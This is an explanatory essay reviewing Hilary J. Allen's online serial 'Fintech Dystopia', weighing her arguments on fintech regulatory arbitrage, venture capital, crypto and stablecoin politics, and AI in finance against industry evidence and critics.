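# Hilary J. Allen's Fintech Dystopia: Silicon Valley's Power in Finance

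## What is Fintech Dystopia, and what does it say fintech firms do?

*Fintech Dystopia: A Summer Beach Read about Silicon Valley Ruining Things* is a free online book by Hilary J. Allen, a professor of financial regulation at American University in Washington, DC. She published it in instalments over the summer of 2025. Fintech here means financial services built on new software, such as lending, payment and trading apps, and crypto exchanges. Allen argues that many of these businesses profit more from avoiding financial law than from better technology, and that they often use the technology as an excuse to avoid the law.

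Allen began her career as a banking lawyer. For seven years she represented banks in leveraged buyouts (takeovers funded largely with borrowed money) and advised on compliance with new financial rules. She then took a master's degree at Georgetown, where a professor brought her onto the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the causes of the 2008 crisis. The work gave her "a healthy skepticism of innovation rhetoric", she told Barry Ritholtz (2026) in the radio interview *Transcript*. Before the crash, opponents of regulating complex new derivatives had argued that the products were innovative and that only sophisticated parties traded them. Even so, she said, she at first accepted that fintech was making finance more efficient, until she noticed that the people telling her so had something to sell.

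According to a reviewer for the libertarian Cato Institute, Allen's first book, *Driverless Finance* (2022), recounts the history of fintech's expansion and sets out her worries about where it might lead. Its prologue imagines volatile crypto assets and automated financial tools setting off the next crisis.

The serial is much less solemn. The introduction and first chapter went online on 2 July 2025 and the last chapter on 29 August, according to RSS Parrot's *Fintech Dystopia* (2025), a log of the site's feed. Chapter 1, "Promises, Promises", is about whether a given technology can do the job its sellers describe. Chapters 2 and 3 challenge two slogans, "democratizing finance" and "banking the unbanked", and chapter 4 covers blockchains, the shared databases that record crypto transactions. Chapter 5 is about AI, and its title crosses out "AI" and replaces it with "Applied Statistics".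 Chapters 6 and 7 cover the worship of innovation and the beliefs of the Silicon Valley elite. Chapter 8, "Silicon Valley, Welfare Queen", is about public subsidies, and chapter 9 is about scepticism and ridicule as defences against hype.

On the first page, Allen predicts that Silicon Valley will "cock things up worse than Wall Street ever did". The podcast publisher New Books Network says in *Hilary Allen, "Fintech Dystopia"* that she wrote for readers outside universities and policy circles. She also had specialists in mind. In *Brave New World*, a guest post for a policy newsletter, Allen (2025) wrote that people who work on financial regulation rarely talk to people who study technology policy, and that she meant the serial to bridge that gap.

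*Fintech Dystopia* has a scholarly companion, *Fintech and Techno-Solutionism* (2025), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*. Allen summarised a draft of the article in early 2024 in the blog post *Fintech and the False Promise of Techno-Solutionism*. The article examines four promises, that fintech will make finance more inclusive, efficient, competitive and secure, and concludes that technology may sometimes be part of a solution but cannot be the whole of it. The article is more guarded than the serial. In it, Allen allows that some fintech business models may have promise, whereas in the serial's opening lines she wants some of the products banned outright.

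Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, reviewed the serial in October 2026. In *You Have to Laugh at Fintech, Or You'll Cry*, Hartzog (2026) called it "the best kind of polemic" and praised its plain explanations of how blockchains and payday loan apps work. He had assigned it in a seminar that spring and asked Allen there why she was so hard on the industry. She answered that the industry deserved every word. The review appeared in Jotwell, a journal that exists to recommend work its contributors like, so it is better evidence of the serial's use in teaching than of whether its claims hold up.

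### Techno-solutionism

Allen attacks what she calls techno-solutionism, the belief that complex social problems can be solved by reducing them to engineering problems. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the idea in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), using the term as an insult. He described a tendency to recast social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions", and warned that the fixes could do more damage than the problems. Complaints about "techno-fixes" go back to the 1960s, but Morozov was particularly worried about the internet, which makes such fixes cheap and lets them spread fast.

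A founder who needs money from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, has good reason to start with a technology those funds currently favour and then look for a problem it might solve. Allen's main example of the trouble this causes is access to banking. In a 2021 survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures US bank deposits, 4.5% of American households had no bank account. Many people without one said they could not meet minimum balances or did not trust banks. An app does not raise anyone's income or repair a history of bad treatment.

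Allen is equally concerned about how the belief affects officials. Regulators who depend on an industry to explain its technology may come to see the world as the industry does, even without a bribe or job offer. She calls this cognitive capture. Regulators in that position hesitate to ask basic questions, including whether the problem was ever technical.

Allen's favourite illustration is Juicero, a start-up that raised more than $100 million for a Wi-Fi-enabled juicer that cost hundreds of dollars. The machine squeezed pouches of juice, but people discovered that they could squeeze the pouches just as well with their bare hands. The example partly weakens her argument, since customers saw through the product quickly. Allen answers that a bad financial app is harder to see through, because users need to understand both the financial product and the technology wrapped around it, and most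 people struggle with the finance alone.

### How the pattern works

Regulatory arbitrage means gaining an advantage by arranging a business so that rules binding its competitors do not apply to it. Wall Street has always done this, as Allen readily says. She thinks financial regulators have learned to see through Wall Street's version and are much less sure of themselves when the cover story involves software. Her model for the newer version is Uber, which credited its matching algorithms and dynamic pricing for growth that owed a great deal to ignoring taxi regulations. In *Why We Need to Stop Subsidizing Venture Capitalists*, a post for a law and political economy blog, Allen sets out the sequence that she traces in the serial:

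1. A firm builds a business model around a particular technology.
2. It tells a story in which the technology solves a real problem, preferably using the words "democratize" and "disrupt".
3. It bends or breaks some laws, and profits from not bearing the cost of compliance.
4. Lawmakers and regulators let this pass, because they are afraid of stopping innovation.
5. The firm grows large enough to persuade them to change the law, so that it never has to comply.

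Legal scholars call the final step "regulatory entrepreneurship", a term Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry coined in 2017 to describe businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plan. These firms ask forgiveness instead of permission, try to become "too big to ban", and mobilize their customers to lobby for them.

Allen's examples from consumer finance vary in how well they show that avoiding a rule, more than the product, explains a firm's success. This is much harder to show than the avoidance itself, which is usually easy to document.

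### Five cases from consumer finance

PayPal is the oldest of these firms. In the United States only banks may take deposits, and PayPal's customers were leaving money in their accounts, which to Allen looks just like depositing it. Several states investigated. Peter Thiel, one of the founders, successfully lobbied Congress and the FDIC to treat the balances as something other than deposits. Allen told Ritholtz that she drew this history mainly from *The Contrarian*, Max Chafkin's biography of Thiel, and that she struggles to see what PayPal offers that a credit card does not. That seems to undersell PayPal. It did escape banking regulation, but people also wanted its product, which let private sellers on eBay accept cards when most had no other way to do so.

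Online lenders use a different method, which critics call rent-a-bank. Many states cap the interest that non-bank lenders may charge, but banks can largely avoid those caps. So a lender without a bank licence can have a partner bank issue the loans, while the lender runs the app and finds the borrowers. Allen names Elevate as an example. Some of these firms say machine learning sets them apart from payday lenders, who make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. The law professor Christopher Odinet found that these firms often charge rates similar to those of payday lenders.

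The figures in this example are invented. A borrower takes a $400 loan for two weeks and pays a $60 fee, which is 15% of the loan. A year contains 26 two-week periods, so the simple annual rate is 26 × 15% = 390%. If the borrower renews the loan every two weeks for a year, they pay $1,560 in fees and still owe the original $400.

Much of the argument about small loans is really about which of those two borrowers is typical.

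With buy-now-pay-later, a provider such as Klarna covers a purchase and the shopper repays in instalments, often four interest-free ones two weeks apart. Providers have argued that this is not a loan, so lending rules do not apply. Allen replies that late fees can make it as expensive as a credit card, and that people who miss a payment are often choosing between the instalment and the rent. *Testimony of Delicia Reynolds Hand* (Hand, 2026), given to Congress for the non-profit Consumer Reports, cites a federal report of December 2025 which found that the average customer takes out 6.3 such loans a year from a single provider, 11% more than the year before. The figure understates the total because it leaves out loans from other providers, and it does not show how many users get into difficulty. Even the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) (2026), a critic of buy-now-pay-later, granted that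 it can be better than a credit card for people who use it sparingly.

Earned wage access, which gives workers part of their pay before payday, is the most contested of these products. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Nickel and Dimed* (2025) distinguishes between apps that work through an employer and recover the advance from payroll, and apps that deal directly with the worker and debit a bank account. Providers such as Earnin say they are giving workers money they have already earned, so there is no loan and no interest. They may charge a subscription, a fee for instant transfer, or a "voluntary" tip. Hand told Congress that some apps pre-select a tip or make the "no tip" option hard to spot.

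Hand testified that some employer-sponsored schemes are free or nearly free, while fees on direct-to-consumer apps can work out to well over 300% a year, and in some documented cases over 1,000% for frequent users. The dollar amounts are smaller than those rates suggest, but still significant for a low-paid worker. *New earned wage access schemes are worsening the affordability crisis*, an opinion piece in American Banker, quotes a New York State lawsuit alleging that one in five users of the MoneyLion app, the heavy users, regularly pays $57 a month in fees and tips, or $684 a year.

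Allen's article is fairer to these apps than the serial's tone might suggest. It cites the legal scholar Nakita Cuttino, who found that earned wage access improves on payday lending in some respects but repeats or worsens its risks in others. Courts have been unreceptive to the claim that no lending takes place. In comments filed with other consumer groups in January, NCLC (2026) counted seven courts that had rejected the providers' arguments within a year.

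Robinhood, the share-trading app, charges no commission. It makes most of its money from payment for order flow, in which large trading firms pay it for its customers' orders and fill them at a profit. These firms pay more for orders in options, which are riskier than ordinary shares, so Robinhood earns more when its customers take bigger risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged that Robinhood gave its users poor prices between 2015 and 2018 while it routed their orders to firms that paid it, as The Intercept reported in *Robinhood Is a Perfect Example of Fintech's Insidious Power* (2021). The SEC and the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, have fined the company for misleading customers about how it makes money. They also penalised it for leaving bots to check who may trade options.

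The Robinhood case fits Allen's sequence loosely. Payment for order flow is legal in the United States, Robinhood is a licensed broker, and regulators did act, though late. Commission-free trading also saved customers money, and established brokers later had to match it.

### The industry's reply

In January 2026 a House subcommittee took evidence from both sides at a hearing on whether fintech benefited consumers. The American Fintech Council (2026), a trade association of fintech firms and their partner banks, argued that its members had made credit cheaper and more widely available. Fintech lenders' share of the market for unsecured personal loans grew from 5% to 38% between 2013 and 2019. The Council also cited Federal Reserve researchers who compared rates across nine bands of credit score and found considerable savings for people who used such loans to pay off credit cards. On rent-a-bank,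 the Council maintains that the bank makes the loan and is the true lender. Zywicki (2026), in *Facilitating Fintech's Future*, makes the academic case that innovations from automated credit scoring to online banking have repeatedly widened access while reducing costs and discrimination.

The credit card finding is the most difficult for Allen's argument, because the borrowers got a cheaper product. If it is right, her claim that the business of "nearly every fintech firm" depends on playing by different rules is too broad, or at least leaves out something important. However, we can learn little about a $400 advance to someone who is short before payday from a cheap loan to someone consolidating card debt.

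For those customers, the Council relied on evidence from Connecticut, which restricted earned wage access in January 2024. More than two thirds of former users surveyed by University of Connecticut researchers said the service had helped their finances, and over a third of families had gone without things they needed since losing it. To fill the gap, 31% borrowed from friends or family, 26% used credit cards, 8% pawned possessions and 6% took out payday loans. These are users' own accounts, with no comparison group, but they are hard to dismiss as evidence that people missed the product. They also weaken the industry's frequent argument that workers would turn to payday lenders without the apps, since few did.

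Allen does not dispute the demand, but she objects to treating it as a sign of success. In a 2023 Federal Reserve survey, 63% of American adults said they could cover a surprise $400 expense with cash, savings or a credit card they would pay off at the next statement. The rest would have had to borrow, sell something or go without. In chapter 2 she writes that "we are kidding ourselves" if we expect private business to fix that kind of insecurity, and that we should not be surprised when firms profit from it. She borrows the phrase "predatory inclusion" to describe access on terms that leave people no more secure than before. In a passage that Hartzog quotes, she adds that many fintech users already had ordinary financial services and gave up legal protections by switching, often without realising it.

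The 2024 collapse of Synapse, a company that linked apps to their partner banks, weakened the claim that supervised banks stand behind the apps. Customers had been promised "FDIC-insured" accounts and then learned, as Hand told the subcommittee, that the insurance depended on accurate records of who owned what. Nobody could say quickly where their money was. Although the banks were regulated, the record-keeping between them and the apps was the weak point.

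Each side has an interest in the numbers it presents. The Council's chief executive, Phil Goldfeder, has accused the consumer groups of relying on "selective datasets". But Hand doesn't seem hostile to technology, since she cites the free employer schemes as proof that early access to wages can be affordable. Those schemes and the 300% apps use much the same software. The price depends on how the provider chooses to charge, which depends on which rules apply. Allen would expect the dispute to be mostly about those rules.

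On 22 December 2025, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued an opinion that the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose their costs, does not cover certain earned wage access products, as Mondaq reported in *Earned Wage Access in the Crosshairs of the Center for Responsible Lending*. A bill backed by the Council would go further. The version before the subcommittee in January excluded earned wage access from the legal definition of credit and overrode state laws that treat it as lending. The House Financial Services Committee passed an earned wage access bill by 29 votes to 22 at the end of June 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *House finance committee passes EWA bill, among others*.

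That looks a lot like the fifth step in Allen's sequence, although the January text also required providers to offer a no-cost option, banned late fees and made providers reimburse customers for overdrafts caused by the providers' errors. Hand called those provisions constructive but still opposed the exemption from credit law, arguing that a product that advances money, collects it later and charges for speed works like credit, whatever it is called.

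## How do venture capital and lobbying sustain fintech and crypto?

Changing the law takes money and patience, and young companies usually have little of either. Allen says much of the money comes from venture capital (VC) funds, which aim to sell their stakes in these companies at a profit. She thinks the way these funds work pushes companies to grow fast and take legal risks, and that the public helps pay for it.

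### How a venture fund makes money

A typical venture capital fund lasts ten or twelve years. Allen explains that each company has only five or six of those years to grow, because the fund's managers need time at the start to choose companies and at the end to sell them. Most of the companies return little or nothing, so a few big successes have to pay for the rest. A fund therefore has no use for a sound business that would take fifteen years to triple in size.

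Fund managers also try to produce those successes themselves. Allen quotes the law professors Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein, who write that the most successful managers "try to build home runs". They advise founders, promote whole industries and lobby. Sometimes they pay for a company to sell below cost until its rivals give up. They also tend to invest in the same fashionable technologies, which leaves less money for founders with other ideas.

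Here is an invented example, using the usual fees and the current top federal tax rates. Investors commit $1 billion to a fund for ten years, and the fund turns it into $3 billion. The managers collect 2% a year, or $20 million, which comes to $200 million over the ten years. They also keep 20% of the $2 billion profit, a share called carried interest, which comes to $400 million. If the government taxed that $400 million as ordinary income, at 37%, the managers would owe $148 million. It mostly taxes carried interest as a long-term capital gain, at 20%, so they owe $80 million and save $68 million. (The example leaves out state taxes and a 3.8% federal surtax, and many real funds reduce their fee in later years.)

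Suppose the same fund pays $20 million for a stake in a lending app that may be illegal. The managers think the app has a one in ten chance of success, which would make the stake worth $600 million. On average the bet pays $60 million, three times its cost. If regulators shut the app down after its customers have lost $200 million, the fund still loses only $20 million, because the law limits an investor's loss to what it invested.

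None of this forces anyone to break rules. Varo, a venture-backed banking app, received a national bank licence in 2020, but getting it took about three years, more than half the time a fund usually has.

### What Allen counts as subsidies

In her post for the law and political economy blog, Allen lists the ways in which she thinks the public subsidises venture capital:

- Limited liability protects a fund's investors from losing more than their stake, whatever the fund comes to owe.
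- Pension funds became a huge source of money after the industry lobbied in the 1970s for looser rules on how they could invest. When Allen wrote, officials were also considering whether to let individuals put their 401(k) retirement savings into venture funds.
- The tax code favours carried interest. Congress came close to ending this in 2022, until Senator Kyrsten Sinema refused to vote for the Inflation Reduction Act unless her colleagues dropped the provision.
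- Low interest rates after the 2008 crisis and during the pandemic left venture investors flush with cash, and start-up valuations soared.
- Governments paid for much of the military and university research that start-ups commercialise.
- Lenient law gives start-ups an advantage over competitors that have to follow the ordinary rules.

The word "subsidy" fits some of these poorly. Shareholders in every corporation have limited liability. Low interest rates helped almost anyone who borrowed or owned assets, and the Federal Reserve raised them steeply in 2022 and 2023. The word best fits the carried interest rule, which gives fund managers a lower tax rate on what looks much like pay. Its defenders say the managers take a risk, as any investor does.

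The pension rule is the item with the best evidence of a public benefit. In *The Economic Impact of Venture Capital* (2021), the finance scholars Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev found that companies with venture backing made up 41% of the value of the US stock market and did 62% of the research and development by public companies. Those figures don't establish that venture capital caused the companies' success, since good companies might have found money elsewhere, so Gornall and Strebulaev also compared the United States with other rich countries before and after the rule change. They estimated that venture capital was responsible for the rise of about a fifth of the 300 largest American public companies.

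Allen grants that venture capital has been good at commercialising technology that others invented. But she argues that businesses have now exploited most of the good uses of software, the internet and smartphones, so investors increasingly look for profit in avoiding rules. That was a reasonable suspicion about lending apps, but it is a poor description of venture capital as a whole now that venture-backed companies lead in AI.

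Anupam Chander, a law professor whom Allen cites, views lenient law much more favorably than she does. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), he argued that American internet companies succeeded largely because of legal changes in the 1990s. Congress and the courts reduced the companies' liability for what their users posted or copied, and privacy law imposed few requirements on them. Other technologically advanced countries did not do the same, and their internet industries lagged.

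Chander and Allen both think that law, as well as engineering, made these companies rich. They disagree about whether the public got a good deal, and the answer may be different for a search engine than for a lender. Allen argues that waiting to see what happens is unacceptable in finance, where mistakes can wipe out people's savings or spread through the whole economy.

### Blockchains and stablecoins

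A bank can keep its records in one database because it controls who may change them. No one has that control over a public blockchain. Many computers each hold a copy of the record, and anyone may join, so a cheat could set up enough fake participants to rewrite it. The designers prevent this by making participation expensive. Bitcoin's participants must perform enormous numbers of otherwise useless calculations, while Ethereum's put up tokens that they can lose if they cheat.

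For this reason Allen calls the technology inefficient by design and says it will always be slower and more cumbersome than a centralised alternative. "Always" is a little strong, since newer blockchains such as Solana process payments quickly for a fraction of a cent. But they require powerful machines that fewer people can afford to run, which rather supports her point about the trade-off.

Allen also objects that no one is accountable for maintaining a blockchain. All software needs repairs, and Bitcoin relies on a small group of developers who have no contract with its users to make them. If someone's tokens are stolen, the victim has no office to contact. Undoing a transaction requires changing the underlying software or splitting the blockchain in two.

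Allen also complains that control is concentrated in practice, so users put up with the drawbacks of decentralisation without getting much of it. Two groups of Bitcoin "miners" have often supplied more than half of the network's computing power between them. In 2021, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, described a "decentralisation illusion" in crypto finance, because someone always has to decide how a system runs. Most ordinary users also go through an exchange. Coinbase, the largest in the United States, acts as broker, exchange and venture investor, and helps validate transactions. Allen says that securities law, properly applied, would require it to separate those businesses.

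Stablecoins are crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and their issuers generally hold assets to back them. Allen's main worry is a run. Suppose an issuer has sold 100 tokens for a dollar each, and its assets fall in value to $95. The first 95 tokens cashed in bring a full dollar each and the last five bring nothing, so every holder has a reason to cash in early. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents after its issuer disclosed that it had $3.3 billion in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC recovered once the government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

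Allen also sees little lawful use for stablecoins in payments. Most people need a bank account to buy them, so they do little for people without one. Where crypto firms do move money more cheaply, she suspects they do it by skipping the identity checks that banks must carry out to stop money laundering.

In the Hoover Institution interview *Fintechs, Stablecoins, And Competition* (2026), the economist Wenxin Du says that the "all-in" cost of sending less than $10,000 abroad is far higher by stablecoin than through a fintech app, and sometimes higher than through a commercial bank. The comparison covers only small transfers, so stablecoins might do better for a company moving millions.

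Du's result supports Allen on stablecoins but is a problem for her wider argument, because transfer apps are also fintech and they outperform banks at a service people need. Du also found that competition benefits customers, as the industry has long claimed. Allen concedes that some fintech may make payments faster or cheaper, but this is hard to reconcile with her claim that fintech has "rarely delivered" on its promises of efficiency and competition.

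### Does securities law fit crypto?

American law requires anyone selling securities to the public to register them and disclose detailed information. Since a 1946 Supreme Court case, the definition of a security has included schemes in which people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Allen thinks this definition plainly covers most crypto tokens. She says that if regulators enforced the law, it would be illegal to create tokens from nothing and sell them to the public, and Coinbase would have far fewer tokens to list.

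The industry and some regulators say that the law fits crypto badly. A company that sells shares has managers, accounts and profits to report, but a token may give its owner no claim on any company, and its creators may have moved on, leaving no one to file the reports. On this view, a token might be a security while its buyers depend on a team of founders and stop being one once the network runs without the founders, but the traditional rules don't specify when that happens.

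Judges have also disagreed about when crypto tokens are securities. In July 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled that Ripple, a crypto company, had sold securities when it sold tokens directly to institutions, but not when it sold the same tokens to anonymous buyers on exchanges. Another judge in the same court rejected that distinction within weeks. The SEC sued Coinbase in 2023 for running an unregistered exchange, and a judge let most of the case proceed after an early challenge. The agency dropped the case in February 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office and before the court made a final ruling.

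The law does have a gap for networks that no one runs. The gap helps the industry less than it seems to, because an exchange that lists hundreds of tokens with identifiable founders cannot claim that most of them belong to such networks. If control also concentrates as much as Allen believes, few tokens would fall into this gap.

### Andreessen Horowitz

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's venture firm, founded in 2009, has backed Coinbase, Robinhood and the wage-advance app Earnin. Crypto suits venture firms because they can often sell tokens to the public years before a company would be ready to list its shares. Token prices also depend heavily on enthusiasm, which makes publicity unusually valuable. Their firm publishes a regular *State of Crypto* report, and in 2021 The New York Times described its hiring and lobbying campaign in Washington as "a bold plan to dominate crypto".

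Allen thinks more than profit drives the support for fintech and crypto. She describes crypto as an ideological project to escape regulation and taxes and get rid of central banks. She also uses the label TESCREAL, which computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres coined for a group of overlapping beliefs about using technology to transcend human limits and secure a vast future. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

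In the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which Allen quotes, Andreessen declares that there is no material problem that "cannot be solved with more technology", and that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The ratio comes from the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. That estimate is an average across American business over half a century, so it is weak evidence about a firm that profits from avoiding a rule.

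TESCREAL is a clumsy label for Andreessen. His manifesto names "existential risk" among the ideas it opposes, while many effective altruists and longtermists consider reducing that risk their most important work. Because the term covers both sides of this disagreement, it doesn't explain much about why either side invests in crypto.

In his 2022 book The Network State, Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of Coinbase and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed that online communities should buy land together and eventually seek recognition as countries. Allen says that Marc Andreessen and Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, back the Network State movement, and that it aims to create what she calls "tech-CEO led dictatorships" with crypto as their infrastructure. Srinivasan describes communities that people choose to join and can leave, although their founders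 would have a great deal of power.

### Election money

Allen writes that the crypto industry accounted for 44% of "all corporate expenditures" in the 2024 election cycle, with most of the money coming from Andreessen Horowitz, Coinbase and Ripple. The figure comes from *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024), a report by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group critical of the industry. An earlier version, *Crypto Corporations Dump $119M Into Attempt To Buy 2024 Elections* (2024), put the share at 48% of a smaller total.

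Public Citizen's count was narrower than Allen's wording suggests. It added up gifts of $5,000 or more from companies to super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to similar "hybrid" committees. The data ended on 30 June 2024, four months before the election. By then companies had given $274 million, including $119 million from crypto companies. The count excluded lobbying, money from individuals, and gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors.

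Coinbase gave $50.5 million and Ripple $49 million. Andreessen Horowitz gave only $1.75 million, so Allen is wrong to name it as one of the main corporate sources. But its founders had personally given $44 million to Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC. That made them very important to the campaign, although the 44% figure counts only corporate money and so excludes theirs.

Public Citizen also found that Fairshake's advertisements did not mention crypto. Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, on grounds unrelated to crypto. The attack seems to have been meant as a message to other politicians. Srinivasan wrote on social media, "Attacking crypto means risking your seat," and Armstrong told the news site Axios that "money moves the needle".

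Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, in July 2025, by 68 votes to 30 in the Senate and 308 to 122 in the House. Issuers must back every token with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets, publish monthly reports on their reserves and follow anti-money-laundering rules. They may not pay interest to holders. In return, they get federal legal status, and approved stablecoins no longer count as securities. The law takes effect no later than January 2027.

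The industry wanted this law and helped elect many of the people who passed it, which fits Allen's account of firms growing until they can change the rules. The law also imposes real obligations on issuers. Its reserve rules should make a run less likely, although issuers may still keep some reserves as bank deposits, which is where USDC's trouble began.

The crypto industry spent even more on the 2026 midterms, with much less success. Camila Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, put the total at more than $170 million, while Lang and Price (2026), in the Reuters article *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, put it at roughly $200 million. The industry spent the most in Ohio, about $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and longtime critic of the industry, from returning to the Senate, but Brown won. Bryan Steil,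 the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat in Wisconsin.

Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. The technology writer Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. White is a prominent critic of crypto, and the $170 million total also comes from her tracker, but her way of judging a win rate is clearly better than Fairshake's.

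The money may still have mattered in some races. Fairshake spent $13.5 million in Nebraska to help Senator Pete Ricketts, who kept his seat, and crypto groups did fairly well in competitive primaries. Democrats had a very good year nationally, which probably hurt the industry's mostly Republican candidates regardless of its spending. By the same reasoning, Fairshake claimed too much credit when Brown lost in 2024, a good year for Republicans. White thinks that much of the industry's power comes from politicians' fear of its money, and that they now have less reason to be afraid.

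The industry had already suffered a defeat in Congress before the election. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. A token could move from the SEC to the CFTC once its blockchain qualified as "mature", according to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary on a legislation website. The bill would also exempt some decentralised finance from certain rules. The industry sees the bill as a way to resolve how tokens fit into securities law. In Allen's view, it would give the industry permission to avoid that law, as it has done for years.

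The House passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to take it up, short of the 60 votes it needed (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). After the election, Daodu noted in *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (2026) that the bill will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027. Two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, have since suggested that a new version could come in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses by then, so the industry will have to negotiate with many of the people it tried to defeat in 2026.

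## What does Allen say about AI in finance, and how has it held up?

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the venture money and excitement around crypto moved to AI. Allen expects investors to defend AI as they defended crypto, by telling regulators that the technology is too new and too complicated for the old rules. She also doubts that the technology can do what its sellers promise. Some of her doubts are about financial data, some are about large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text to generate language, and some are about the amount of money going into AI. These doubts rest on different evidence, and some have held up better than others.

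### "Applied statistics"

Allen prefers to call AI "applied statistics", a name the science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested. On her account, an AI tool searches data for patterns and uses them to make predictions or decisions, without identifying cause and effect. People choose the data, label it and adjust how much weight the tool gives it. She thinks the phrase "artificial intelligence" hides the part people play in the result.

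Allen approves of some uses of AI. She told Ritholtz that spotting fraudulent card payments is an "A plus" use, and that tools for reading medical scans may well be good too. She objects to LLMs and to companies that sell them as replacements for workers. In a brief on financial services, the Roosevelt Institute (2024), a progressive think tank, also called LLMs a form of applied statistics, but added that the technology was neither good nor bad in itself.

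The label describes the method fairly well, but not how much the method can achieve. It is also a little out of date if it means only picking the most likely next word, which is how Allen described LLMs to Ritholtz. Developers first train models to predict the next word, then train them further by rewarding good answers, including answers that a computer can check.

### Rare crises

Fraud detection works well partly because banks have so many examples. Customers make billions of card payments, and banks usually learn fairly soon which were fraudulent. Crises are much rarer, and Allen writes in her newsletter post that "we only have one market history", a single record of how credit, markets and liquidity behave together in a panic. So AI tools can't come close to predicting tail risk, the risk of rare, extreme losses.

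If a severe crisis had a 2% chance of happening in any year, there would be about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that a model trained on 50 years of data had no crisis to learn from. Recording prices every second instead of every day would add far more data without adding any crises.

This is a good argument, though it is older than AI. Banks' risk models failed badly in 2008, when defaults far exceeded the maximum losses they had projected, as the political scientist Erin Lockwood recalls in *Will 2026 Bring Financial Crisis?*, a collection of short essays by Admati, Allen and colleagues (2025). Human risk managers also have only one history to work from, but they can think through a crisis that hasn't happened yet. Regulators make large banks do this in stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in an imagined recession. An LLM trained on accounts of bank runs in other countries and centuries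 might even help write the scenarios. The argument is strongest against a tool that fits patterns to recent prices with no expert checking the output, which is the use that worries Allen most.

AI could also change the markets it is used to predict. If many funds rely on similar models, they may all sell at once, and data from when they behaved differently will be a poor guide. The Bank of England raised this concern about AI trading in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). According to Crosman's *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier has also urged bank regulators to address the risks to banks and markets early. These are still mostly warnings about what could happen.

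### Biased records and apparent neutrality

Allen argues that if some racial groups had fewer chances to build wealth, and lenders were less patient with them when they fell behind, their credit records will make those groups look like worse risks.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of two groups, and 100 in each group fall behind. Loan officers give extra time to 60 of the late payers in the first group but only 20 in the second. Everyone who gets extra time repays and the rest default, so the records show 40 defaults in the first group and 80 in the second. A model trained on those records will rate the second group as twice as risky, although both groups got into difficulty equally often. If the groups differ by race, deleting race from the data may not help, because a postcode or a shopping habit can stand in for it.

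Human loan officers caused the problem in this example, so it is fair to compare a biased model with the biased people it replaces. Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison for American mortgages in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era*. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. The gap at fintech lenders was about the same as at other lenders for one major type of mortgage, and smaller for some others. This supports Allen's view that software doesn't remove discrimination, but gives no reason to think software generally makes it worse.

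Allen also worries that people will trust a computer's answer because it looks neutral, and that this could weaken the rules on bank capital, the shareholders' money that a bank must have to absorb losses. Where the rules let a bank use its own risk model, a lower estimate of losses reduces the capital it must have. A bank could get a lower estimate by training its model on data that leave out crises, then press regulators to accept the output as proof that it complies. Allen presents this as a possibility and grants that banks were gaming capital rules long before machine learning. She says simpler rules would do a lot to stop this gaming.

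She sees a similar danger for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. She praised Rohit Chopra, then head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for saying that the law had no exception for "fancy new technology", and wondered whether other regulators would follow. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal banking agencies excluded AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, from their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach. Banks using agents must still obey the law, but they have less official advice on how to do it.

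### Did LLMs hit a wall?

In February 2026 Ritholtz mentioned lawyers who had filed briefs citing cases an AI had made up, and said people assumed the tools would improve. "But it won't," Allen replied. She said LLMs do not reason and nobody can make them care about accuracy. She saw growing acceptance that the models were "as accurate as they are going to get".

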